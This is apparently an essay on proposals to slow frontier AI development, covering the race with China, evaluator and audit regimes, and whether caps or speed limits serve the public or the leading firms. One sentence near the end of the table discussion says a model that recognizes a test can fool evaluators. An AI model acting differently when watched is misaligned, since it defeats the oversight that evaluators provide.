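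Lawmakers could meet most of this objection by applying the rules only to models above a high threshold of capability. A small company that adapts an existing model for dentists would not need an evaluator. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, is a harder case. A rule aimed at such abilities would help Anthropic's business, but it might also be right, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The clearest sign of protectionism would be a rule that burdened cheap models well below the level that anyone, including the leading developers, considers dangerous.

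### The argument from China

The White House has mostly argued that slowing down would hand the lead to China. Its early policy was to innovate rapidly without guardrails to beat China, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That policy had softened by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models. But Trump still treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, Basu reports, and the Accord lets companies press ahead.

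A rough calculation shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose American developers would reach some critical level of capability in 12 months at full speed, and Chinese developers are six months behind. That gap is within the range that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for open-weight models' hacking abilities. If the Americans drop to half speed, they would reach that level after 24 months, while Chinese developers at full speed would reach it after 18. The American companies could take up to six extra months without being overtaken, but not the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

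Getting a full extra year would require slowing Chinese developers by at least a quarter, so that they too needed 24 months. Amodei wants to do this partly by restricting exports of advanced chips, and he supports three bills in Congress for that purpose. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers, if some of their speed comes from studying what American companies release. Nobody knows how large that effect is. If it is small and advanced chips still reach China despite the controls, a slowdown by American companies alone would add several months and then have to end.

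The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, instead wants a pause and an international deal. A deal would remove the Chinese threat that makes a longer American delay so risky, and a pause would give researchers time that isn't limited by the size of the American lead. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would get ahead is a good argument against a one-sided pause, but a weaker one against a pause that both sides could verify. However, neither government has agreed to a verified pause, and a secret training run would be much harder to find in a military data center than at a company full of outside evaluators.

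The U.S. and Chinese governments share some interests. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a piece from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva. The White House has since taken steps toward a hotline the two governments would use to report AI incidents to each other. Neither measure would slow developers down, but a hotline would give officials practice in telling each other unwelcome things. They would need that practice before they could trust each other on something as important as a training limit.

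### Four tests of a joint slowdown

An outsider can judge whether a slowdown serves the public without guessing at anyone's motives. The relevant facts are who sets the limit, who verifies it, whether the companies leave prices and access alone, and whether the limit binds the people who proposed it.

| Proposal | Who sets it | Who verifies it | Prices and access | Does it bind its authors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
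| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | The evaluators it admits | Unaffected | Yes, while Anthropic keeps its promise |
| White House Accord | The companies and the White House | Auditors whom the companies choose | Unaffected | Only morally |
| OpenAI's common limit | Developers together | Nobody yet | Unaffected directly, though prices may fall more slowly | Probably soon, if the limit is near 0.70 |
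| Amodei's proposed law | Congress | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Depends on the wording | Yes, if it covers the leading models |

Amodei's proposed law has the best answer to who should set the limit, and OpenAI's proposal has the worst, though OpenAI could improve it by asking a public body to choose the number. None of the proposals handles verification well enough yet. Even Amodei's law would rely on evaluators, and a model that recognizes a test can fool them.

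A slowdown in training doesn't have to mean less AI for users such as nurses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research and future models as on computing to serve customers. Moving a quarter of the research spending to customer service would roughly double the amount spent on serving customers, which could mean lower prices and fewer usage limits. Prices and access are the easiest things for outsiders to watch. If developers announce a slowdown and the prices of their existing models then rise together, customers would have reason to suspect a cartel.

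Whether a limit constrains the developers who set it depends a good deal on its form. OpenAI's score fell by less than 0.10 between 2022 and the end of 2025, and then by at least 0.16 in under 11 months. At that rate, its unreleased model, now at 0.73, is about two months from 0.70, so a limit there would stop OpenAI almost at once. A competitor three months behind could keep going until it reached the same limit, and OpenAI would lose its lead.

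A speed limit favors the leader much more than a fixed cap does. If everyone trains at half speed, a competitor three months behind needs six months to get where the leader is today. The leader keeps its advantage for twice as long and spends less to do so. A speed limit may still be justified, since it may be the only thing that prevents runaway self-improvement. But a leader that proposes one should expect people to ask what it is giving up, and it would have a better answer if it also accepted a fixed cap that its rivals could catch up to.
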